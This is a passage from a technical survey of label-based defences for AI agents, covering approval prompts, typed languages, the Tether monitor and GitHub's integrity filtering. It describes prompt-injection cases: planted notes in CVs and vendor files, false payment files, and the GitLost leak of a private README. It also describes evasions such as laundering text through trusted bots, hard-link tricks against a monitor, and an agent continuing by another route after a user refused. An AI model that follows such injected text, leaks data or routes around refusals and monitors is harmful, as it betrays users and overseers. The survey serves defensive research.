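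*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to a more varied test of 28 linked websites and 56 tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. With five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, its browser agent averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard, a defence that asks only when data crosses from one site to another, averaged 0.22. But when the attacker could dictate the model's output after it read untrusted text, between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard and none against SPIDES. Approval counts are therefore comparable only between agents that offer the same protection.

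### Whether people catch malicious requests

Both studies assume that people decide correctly. Kolluri and colleagues measured interventions in runs without attacks, where a person would have good reason to approve. For runs with attacks, they assume that a person would stop any action that came from an injection. The runtime guarantees that someone sees the request, but that person's answer then determines whether the attack fails. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent prompts cause confirmation fatigue, in which people start approving without thinking.

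Evidence from 2026 suggests that the assumption is badly wrong for routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one such command, so the decline compares different people and may not be due to fatigue alone. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Even so, testers who had seen few prompts still let about five in six dangerous commands through.

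In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they examine some requests more closely than others. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

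*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. A refusal has a clearer effect in a labelled runtime, because the context's label still applies to whatever the agent tries next. In an Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Interruptions can catch an agent going astray, but they can't undo an email that has already been sent.

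Prompting people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them.

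The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the second group saw only the actions that its rules referred back to it. Some of the extra actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have welcomed them. But of the 23 people in that group who were asked whether the agent could read their bank transactions, 15 agreed, although no task required it. The extra actions came from the agent itself, and no attacker was trying to make the requests look reasonable.

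People who endorse data may not notice that an attacker has tampered with it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. With a single warning at the start, people noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than others under all three warnings. None of the participants had to endorse a document, and a direct question might have made them look harder, but a person who endorses an email has to notice much the same kind of tampering.

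Current products offer few alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask very often or to let a model review actions with little transparency or user control. Anthropic chose the second approach for its auto mode, which uses a classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic was justifying its own product change, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss.

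This complicates the case for keeping models out of approval decisions. Injected text cannot directly take control of a person's answer, as it can a model's, but that advantage is worth little if the person approves almost everything. The experiment also used obvious commands that nobody had written to deceive the classifier. When the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to find its weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

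### Showing origins and new recipients

A runtime that labels data has information that an ordinary approval prompt lacks. Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs could highlight where untrusted data came from, what the agent is about to share more widely, and with whom. Labels are better suited to this than an explanation written by the model, which may repeat the attacker's claims, because an attacker cannot rewrite them. The prompt in Microsoft's Teams policy lists people by user ID, which few users would recognise, so a finished product would need to show names. Microsoft reports no user tests of such dialogs, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the dialogs to future work.

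Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

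They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
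| The same facts, with a statement linking the data's history to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of linking the facts together is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, it gave no advantage, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw contained an attack, so people who rarely see one would probably be less suspicious and do worse.

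The study supports showing where data came from, but it did not isolate the effect of naming the people who would gain access, or ask anyone to endorse data. Its better prompts take 33 seconds each, so ten approvals would take Alex five and a half minutes. That pace may be reasonable for a few unusual requests, but not for hundreds of routine ones.

These prompts also depend on the software that tracks the data's history. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, and a person reading the prompt would have had no warning about the other 13. The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, blocking cut the runs that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest that code should block the violations it can identify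 and ask a person only when its records are incomplete, stating in the prompt what evidence is missing.

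## Enforcement by compilers, proofs and verified monitors

A runtime can clear untrusted data deliberately or by mistake. It happened by mistake when one CaMeL agent copied planted text into its instructions to another. Several research groups try to prevent such mistakes by having the model write its actions in a programming language whose interpreter or compiler enforces the limits on every program. Another group lets the agent use an ordinary shell and proves properties of the monitor that checks its commands.

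### LLMbda: a language with a label on every value

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and every operation computes the label of its result. In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The empty set {} means trusted and public, and the join of two labels is their union.

The conversation with the model is part of the program's state and has its own label. Four operations control it:

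- `send` adds a message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's.
- `recv` gets the model's reply, which the interpreter parses as code and runs.
- `fork` runs an expression on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A program can build a quarantined model from these parts. It forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the untrusted text and returns the answer with its label. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, while an LLMbda program can apply it where it is useful.

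The interpreter runs code in the model's reply with the program counter at the conversation's label. If Sofia's issue is in the conversation, everything the code computes carries at least U, so the interpreter never needs to determine whether the code is malicious. Tools use `assert` to stop the program if a value's label exceeds a given limit. An email tool, for example, can require that the subject and body do not carry U.

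Only `endorse` can remove U. It takes a target label and a value, and gives the result this label:

- **Integrity:** the join of the program counter's integrity and the target's.
- **Confidentiality:** the join of the program counter's confidentiality and the value's.

Two small cases show how this limits the operation:

| Case | Program counter | Value | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a password that a stranger typed into a form | {} | {U, S} | {} | {S} |
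| Endorsing an address inside a branch that a stranger's email selected | {U} | {U} | {} | {U} |

In the first case, the new label takes its integrity from the target and its confidentiality from the password, so the password becomes trusted but stays secret, whatever target the program names. In the second, the program runs something like "if the email asks for a payment, endorse the address in it". The condition depends on the email, so the program counter carries the untrusted label U inside the branch. The endorsement runs without an error, but joining the result's label with the program counter's label restores U, and the payment tool still refuses the address. The same happens if an attacker gets the model to write `endorse` in code the model produces after reading the email.

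The first case differs from nonmalleable information flow, which forbids endorsing data that is both secret and untrusted. LLMbda allows such endorsements, so its `endorse` rule alone would not stop a bidder from submitting "Alice's bid plus one". The second case resembles the compilers' test for robust declassification, which also depends on the program counter.

### The noninterference theorems

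A noninterference theorem for agents has to compare probabilities, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt and some runs never finish. If every run finishes, LLMbda's theorem guarantees that two starting states give an observer the same probability of each possible result when they differ only in data the observer may not see.

If some runs don't finish, the two sets of probabilities must be *compatible*, meaning that a single distribution, with total probability at most 1, is at least as large as both of them for every result. Write μ<sub>1</sub>(q) and μ<sub>2</sub>(q) for the probabilities of a visible result q from the two states, and d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> for the probabilities of not finishing. Compatibility then implies that

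½ Σ |μ<sub>1</sub>(q) − μ<sub>2</sub>(q)| ≤ (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>) / 2

Suppose a program asks the model for a random letter, A or B, gets stuck if the letter doesn't match a secret bit, and otherwise prints the letter. It prints A half the time from one starting state and B half the time from the other, so anyone who sees a letter learns the secret. The program still satisfies the theorem, because the distribution "A half the time, B half the time" covers both cases. Half the runs from each state get stuck, so the probability of printing a given letter can differ between the states by up to ½, as it does here. If only 2% of runs got stuck, the probabilities could differ by at most 2 percentage points.

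A run stopped by an `assert` also counts as unfinished. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an agent that policies often block, especially if outside software can restart it, with each restart leaking a little more information to that software. Garby and colleagues criticise earlier systems mainly for this kind of boundary between labelled code and ordinary, untracked code, so they wrote their own agent's retry loop in LLMbda.

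The theorem covers every program that does not use `endorse`, including code the model writes during a run. For integrity, this means an attacker's text cannot change a trusted result, apart from the exception for unfinished runs.

The "insulated" theorem covers programs that do use `endorse`. For an observer who looks only at secrecy and ignores integrity, noninterference still holds whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. Endorsement therefore cannot leak secrets, but the theorem gives no protection against endorsing the wrong data. Swapping the secrecy and integrity halves of the label gives the matching result that declassification cannot damage integrity.

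Lean has checked all of these proofs. A further theorem connects them to the interpreter, a Lean program that calls the model. This theorem assumes that the model's replies follow the probabilities in the mathematical description. The network call to the model is ordinary, unverified code. The proofs also treat tools and data sources as parts of the program, so whoever writes the tool library must still label the sources correctly and put an `assert` at every sensitive sink.

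### Two successful attacks on the banking agent

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. Its planner writes a program for the task, then tests and repairs it on invented data until it works. The program runs on the real data only after that, because repairing it once real data had entered the conversation would taint every later version.

Randori's planner may include `endorse` in its program, so a model can clear data, but the model must decide to do so before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

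The tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks comprised 1,296 runs, covering every combination of 16 user tasks, nine attacks and three models, each repeated three times. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 and the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the payment details, so the payment tool accepted them.

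This is consistent with the insulated theorem, since no secret leaked. The planner was allowed to endorse data, and it endorsed a false file. Removing `endorse` blocks the attack but also prevents honest tasks of the same kind. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 attack-free runs when it could endorse data and 30 of 48 when it couldn't. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26.

The figure of two successful attacks in 1,296 runs overstates the evidence that the labels work. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain, so planning in advance is enough to stop it. Both successful attacks were among the 423 runs of the other 47 combinations. That is still a low rate, but it comes from a small set of cases on one simulated bank.

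Garby and colleagues describe two ways to restrict the planner's power. One is to mark every endorsed value and forbid endorsing a marked value again, which stops an attacker from building on an earlier endorsement. Randori's banking programs endorse each value directly and only once, so this restriction should not affect them.

The other endorses only values from a fixed list. The program must endorse the value first, then compare the trusted copy with the list and return that copy only if it matches. If the program checks the untrusted value first, the check taints the program counter and the endorsement has no effect. A fixed list suits categories such as "invoice" or "complaint", but not new account numbers, which the banking agent most often has to endorse. No one has yet formally proved what either restriction guarantees.

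### Capture checking: permissions in a function's type

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing language, Scala 3, to keep an agent from revealing secrets. Its server, TACIT, runs the agent's Scala code only if it compiles. The code needs a capability, in Hardy's sense, to open a folder, contact a website or start another program.

Capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala compiler, records in each function's type which capabilities the function may use. A function of type `String -> String` takes a string and returns a string, and uses no capabilities. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes a string and may use the file `f`.

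Secret files reach the agent's code inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The code can work on the contents by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)     // compiles; the result stays wrapped
secret.map(text => outbox.write(text))   // does not compile: it uses outbox
```

The first function can change the text but cannot send it anywhere. Another method, `reveal`, opens the wrapper, but it requires a capability that the agent lacks and a person with clearance may hold. The agent's code cannot forge this capability, so it cannot declassify the text itself. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the text, but the model receives only asterisks. To summarise a secret document, the code can call a separate, trusted model that has no tools, and the summary comes back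 wrapped.

The tests used a software project with a folder of secrets. Each of two models faced 120 combinations of task and injection, plus 11 user requests for the secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, one attack counted as a success, which Garby and colleagues attribute to scoring that penalised the agent for quoting a hotel review word for word.

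Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did using ordinary tool calls. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of tasks through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls. On two sets of customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better with Scala.

Computer-checked proofs show that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound. The agent's code must also compile in "safe mode", which bans features such as unchecked type casts and reflection (looking up code by name while the program runs), because they can hide the use of a capability. Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees. They trust the compiler, the library that hands out capabilities, the software that runs the code, the model that reads secrets, and any library module its programmer has marked as safe.

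The guarantee does not cover wrong answers, timing leaks, or programs that the agent starts outside Scala. It also protects secrets better than actions, because an injected instruction can still make the agent misuse a capability it properly holds, such as the right to write to a file.

### LACUNA: the code around a call sets its permissions

In TACIT, the agent submits finished pieces of code to a server. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the model call inside a larger program. A developer writes `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")` where the program needs a number. When the program reaches that line, the model writes code to produce the number, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. If the code fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

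The model's code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities visible where the program calls the model, so the developer sets its permissions by choosing where to place the call. Suppose a block of the program has a capability `io` for reading files. Inside the block, the model may write code that reads a file and returns its text. If the code instead returns a function that would read files later, the compiler rejects it, because `io` would outlive the block. This check limits how long a permission lasts without the runtime records that Agent libOS and APPA need, though the code can use `io` repeatedly while the block is running.

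The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so none of it runs and the balance stays at 100. Compile-time checking does not undo the effects of code that compiles and then fails halfway through.

LACUNA can also put a model call inside `Classified`'s `map` method. A trusted local model then reads the secret text and writes code suited to it, while the compiler prevents that code from sending anything out. With TACIT alone, the agent has to write the function without reading the document.

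Zhao and colleagues rely on the soundness of the Scala compiler, applied to code that the model writes, and offer no separate proof. About 400 test programs behaved as expected. They also trust the runtime and the developer's own program. If the developer leaves an unnecessary capability visible, a model under an attacker's influence can use it. Without safe mode, generated code can also escape through reflection or by starting an outside process.

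The typed code was harder for models to write than ordinary tool calls. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for the retail tasks.

### A subagent that keeps its tools

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a similar idea in Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside the program. The paper's tool, ELBA, also runs the model's code only after the type checker accepts it.

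One of ELBA's policies lets an agent write a bibliography using only records from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that fetches a record returns it in a type called `Trusted`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. Only the library can create a `Trusted` value. The agent may sort and filter the records with any code, but it cannot turn its own text into a trusted record. In effect, only the library's author can endorse a citation. In 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

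For general labels, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an established Haskell library with floating labels. Tools check a computation's *current label* before they act. The function `toLabeled` runs part of a program separately. The current label can rise while that part runs but returns to its old value afterwards, and `toLabeled` returns the result in a wrapper that carries the higher label.

An agent can use `toLabeled` to call a subagent that reads a stranger's web page. Unlike the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, the subagent keeps its tools, and LIO checks each call against what the subagent has read. The subagent might fetch a second public page, but it could not call a tool that requires trusted input. It can then draft a direct message and return it in a labelled wrapper. The outer agent passes the wrapper to a sending tool without opening it, so the agent's own label does not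 change, and the tool checks the recipient and the contents against the policy.

A subagent cannot loosen its parent's limits. The type that the parent's code expects also applies to the subagent's code, although the parent may choose a stricter one.

On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four recent models resisted all the usual attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a completely successful injection. Whenever a subagent received text containing an attack, they replaced its entire prompt with that text, so that it followed the attacker's instructions directly. Each model faced 735 such runs:

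| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 16–42% | 67–76% |
| With policies | 0% | 40–48% |

The benchmark's own scoring flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs, but Zhou and colleagues checked these by hand and found no violations. This is stronger evidence than a low attack rate against a model that usually resists, because the defence worked after the model had failed. The policies also blocked useful work. Without an attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, and took about three times as long.

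Zhou and colleagues give a pen-and-paper proof that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for every well-typed program also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the code it returns and runs that code. The result is an ordinary program, so the existing guarantee applies.

The proof holds whatever the model writes, but it assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same request and that subagents can call further subagents only to a limited depth. The whole agent, including its retry loop, must also be written in the typed language. The proof does not show that a policy is right. LIO still checks labels at run time, so a program that compiles can stop with a label error after some of its tool calls have taken effect.

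### Tether: checking what a shell command does

Coding agents often work through a shell, where one short command can start a program of any size. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, published a monitor for such agents in November 2026. It determines what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
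2. Tether translates this record into abstract actions, such as reading a file, copying one file to another, uploading a file or gaining administrator rights.
3. A policy engine written in Lean checks each action against the labels on the files and on the agent's context.
4. Tether forwards a held request only if the policy has allowed every action so far. It keeps the file changes if the policy allows the command's actions, and otherwise discards them.

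Suppose an agent may upload a status report to a website but must not send out the company's list of servers. The same upload command gets different answers before and after a copy:

| Command | Label on the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | public | allowed |
| Copy the server list over the report | changes to sensitive | allowed |
| Upload the report | sensitive | blocked |

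Copying the list through several temporary files would not remove its label, because each copy keeps the label. If a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. If a program prints its output for the agent, the agent's context gets the labels of the files the program read.

The agent has no way to declassify or endorse data. Sistla and colleagues left out both operations because their test policy did not need them, but they say both would be easy to add. A file's label can fall when the agent deletes the file or replaces its contents, since the old data is no longer there. The operator decides on other exceptions before the agent starts, by listing in the policy the hosts that may receive sensitive data and the paths that a task may change.

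Lean has checked proofs at two levels. The first concerns the policy engine, whatever the policy:

- If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules beside it cannot allow the action.
- A policy cannot bypass another policy that it lists as required.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

At the second level, which concerns the 24 rules of the test policy, Sistla and colleagues prove that seven properties hold after any sequence of actions the rules allow. For example, secret data never enters the agent's context if none is there at the start, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. They used a language model to write the proofs, but Lean checks each one, so nobody has to trust the model.

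The weak point is the translation in step 2. The proofs apply to abstract actions and don't establish that Tether derives the right actions from system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested this part by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways and comparing the results with the correct labels. They also tested the monitor against an attacking agent on only ten tasks. The agent exploited gaps such as hard links, which give one file two names, and its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The trusted computing base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer and the proxy.

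The main tests replayed recorded work from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. The comparison is with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

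Given the same policy, the classifier raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed 37 attacks, including some hidden inside scripts. These totals include only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate on new tasks may be higher. Because the runs were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to Tether.

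Tether cannot stop an agent from planting a bug in a file it is allowed to edit, because that breaks no rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content. Tether can detect the use of databases and background processes, but it can't yet follow data through them, so a strict policy has to block them. It reads encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests.

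The monitor also cannot guarantee noninterference, because that requires comparing runs and it examines only one at a time. Implicit flows therefore remain possible. It can also count data as read when the agent never used it. For example, a search through the whole disk opens secret files even if it finds nothing in them, and Tether then blocks the agent's later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

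## Systems in use at GitHub and Microsoft

Tether and the typed languages are research systems, but GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have built label checks into software that developers can run. GitHub's checks are part of a released product and mainly control what an agent may read. Microsoft's checks are in prototypes that carry labels from one tool call to the next.

### What GitHub's agents are allowed to see

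GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, for jobs such as sorting new issues and investigating failed tests. A developer writes a Markdown file. Its header sets the triggers, permissions, tools and model, and its body contains the agent's instructions. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub announced general availability for every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026).

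These agents read issues that anyone can open, as Alex's does. GitHub therefore filters items by who wrote them and who has vetted them, using the levels described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. The most trusted level comes first, the reverse of the order used for labels so far:

| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
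| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators; everything in a private repository; items by trusted users and bots |
| `unapproved` | Items by people who have contributed to the repository, or are doing so for the first time |
| `none` | Items by everyone else, including Sofia |
| `blocked` | Items by users on a block list |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level. When the agent requests the open issues, a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes any below that level, logs each removal and passes on the rest. If the author sets no minimum, GitHub sets it to `approved` for public repositories and applies no filter to private ones.

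In FIDES, reading Sofia's issue would taint the agent's context and restrict its later calls. GitHub's agent instead has a fixed minimum trust level for what it reads, so its context doesn't become less trusted as it works. This resembles the certifier in Flume, which let Charlie's editor read only endorsed files. The fixed minimum avoids label creep, but it also prevents the agent from reading what Sofia wrote.

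An agent that answers the public needs a lower minimum. GitHub suggests `unapproved`, which still excludes Sofia, for sorting community issues, and `none` for detecting spam, provided someone reviews the output before it takes effect. At `none`, only the block list filters anything, so the workflow has to rely on its other defences.

### The label system underneath

GitHub Next bases the filter on decentralized information-flow control, as Flume did. Every item and agent has a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags. A file from a private repository might carry the secrecy tag `repo:myorg/web-app`, and a collaborator's comment might carry the integrity tag `approved:myorg/web-app`.

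Reads and writes follow Flume's rules for messages between processes. For example, an agent may read an item only if the agent has all the item's secrecy tags and the item has all the integrity tags the agent requires.

A component called a guard assigns the tags. GitHub's guard can determine, for example, that a comment's author is a collaborator or that a commit is on the default branch. A separate reference monitor compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To add a source such as the issue tracker Jira, developers write a new guard without changing the monitor. This keeps the monitor small, as Anderson required. But the guards also belong to the trusted computing base, because a guard can endorse a stranger's comment by giving it the wrong tag.

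### Who can raise an item's level

Raising an item's level is endorsement, and GitHub offers several ways to do it:

| Method | Who controls it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | People who may merge into the default branch | The change becomes `merged` |
| Trusted users | People who control the workflow's settings | Everything the listed users write becomes at least `approved` |
| Trusted bots | GitHub, through a built-in list that settings can extend | Everything the bots write becomes at least `approved` |
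| Approval labels | Reviewers who label issues and pull requests | The labelled item becomes at least `approved` |
| Reactions, such as a thumbs-up | By default, people who are themselves at `approved` or above | The item becomes `approved`; this feature is off unless the author enables it |

People can also lower an item's level. A refusal label reduces an item to `none`, even if the item has an approval label or a trusted author. Blocking a user overrides everything else.

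The agent's model can't raise a level directly, but two of these methods could let it do so indirectly. The gateway checks who added a reaction, but the documented rule for approval labels checks only whether the item carries the label. One of GitHub Next's examples accepts `triaged` as an approval label. If an agent that sorts strangers' issues can add that label, a model that has read Sofia's text can endorse that text for every workflow that accepts `triaged`. Workflow authors can prevent this by reserving approval labels for people.

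Trusted bots create a similar problem. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes its own coding agent, Copilot, and under GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a workflow's trusted-bot setting cannot remove a bot from that list. If Copilot quotes Sofia's issue in a comment, the comment's level depends on Copilot's standing, so another agent may receive Sofia's words as `approved`. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same kind of laundering between CaMeL agents.

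Most of these settings are in the workflow file's header, so anyone who can get a change to that file merged can alter them. The lists of trusted users, blocked users, approval labels and refusal labels can also come from variables set for a whole repository or organization, which the runtime adds to the workflow's own lists. A security team can therefore block an account everywhere, but someone with access to the same variables can also make an account trusted everywhere. A workflow's author can't remove an entry the organization has added, and can override it only by blocking that user or refusing individual items.

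The filter is weaker for commands that run before the agent starts, such as a script that collects recent issues. For these commands, it applies the minimum level and the repository limits, but not the user and label lists. A setup script can therefore receive a collaborator's issue that has a refusal label. If the script saves that issue to a file and the agent later opens the file, the agent reads an issue that a reviewer had tried to hide from it.

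### Safe outputs

Integrity filtering limits what the agent reads, and a mechanism called safe outputs limits what it can write. GitHub runs the agent in a sandbox with read-only access by default. A comment then takes these steps:

1. The workflow's author allows comments as an output.
2. The agent submits the text of a comment. It has no permission to post the comment itself.
3. The runtime stores the request and checks it.
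4. A separate job, which has permission for this kind of write, posts the comment.

An agent that follows Sofia's instructions therefore can't push code if the workflow's author has allowed only comments. The protections don't apply if the author gives the agent job write permissions directly or adds custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). GitHub's documentation tells people to supervise the workflows carefully and use them at their own risk.

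The checks can restrict the type of write, but they don't establish that its content is harmless. A threat detector can also examine the agent's output, but a workflow's author can set it to warn instead of block. In July 2026, one of the project's own workflows opened a pull request after GitHub's detector had failed to produce a result, with a warning that a person had to review the output.

### GitLost

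On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security published *GitLost*, which demonstrates a data leak through a comment that an AI agent was permitted to post. The agent, working in a public repository, read the README file of a private repository in the same organization and posted its contents in a public comment. The attacker needed to be able to open an issue but did not need credentials for the organization.

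The workflow had four relevant settings:

- It started when someone assigned an issue.
- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could post a comment in reply.
- It could read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

Together, these settings recreate the case of Alex and Sofia. According to GitHub's documentation from May 2026, an agent could by default read only its own repository and public ones. If somebody supplied a token with wider access, the setting for permitted repositories defaulted to "all", meaning every repository the token could open. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* accordingly blames both an over-permissioned workflow and a failed guardrail.

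Safe outputs could not have stopped this leak, because posting a comment was an allowed action. It is less clear why integrity filtering didn't stop it. A stranger's issue has the level `none`, so the default minimum for public repositories should have hidden it. One possible explanation is that the gateway filters what the agent fetches, but the text of the issue that starts a workflow reaches the agent directly.

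Secrecy labels are the natural defence here, but according to GitHub Next's account of the filter, the system tracked secrecy without enforcing it. The gateway lets an output channel list the secrecy tags it accepts. However, for an agent that may read all repositories, GitHub's *MCP Gateway* gives the list as `*`, which accepts every tag, so the check blocks nothing for the agents with the widest access.

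By default, if a workflow's repository is public, GitHub's gateway now lets the agent read only public repositories, even if its token allows more. This rule was not in the gateway specification from May but was in place by 12 July. Version 0.82.9, released on 13 July, also blocked agents that use GitHub's command-line tool from accessing private repositories from public ones. GitHub's notes on these changes do not mention GitLost, although Noma had reported the flaw to GitHub before publishing it.

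The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the researchers believed no code fix was possible. That may be true of the prompt injection, but the new default should stop the demonstrated leak even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, because the agent can't open the private file.

Some organizations want agents to move private data into public places, for example to publish release notes. A workflow's author can permit this with the setting `private-to-public-flows: allow`, which turns off both the limit on reading and a check on whether the destination is public. The compiler rejects this setting in strict mode. A narrower version, which also works in strict mode, exempts only named tool servers from the destination check.

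The broad setting is a standing permission to declassify everything the agent can read, in every run, whereas a release in Agent libOS covers one message. Whoever merges the workflow file grants this permission. Copilot wrote the code for the setting, and a human collaborator merged it.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

GitHub's gateway doesn't share its labels with other software, whereas Microsoft's prototypes, described in June 2026, send labels between an agent's runtime and its tools. Microsoft puts the labels in `_meta`, an optional metadata field in Model Context Protocol messages, in both the request to a tool and the result. Software that doesn't recognize the field's contents can ignore them.

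Each label names the part of the message it applies to. The address `$` means the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` means the text the agent wants to send. A part without its own label inherits the label of whatever contains it. The text can therefore have a different list of readers from the rest of the call.

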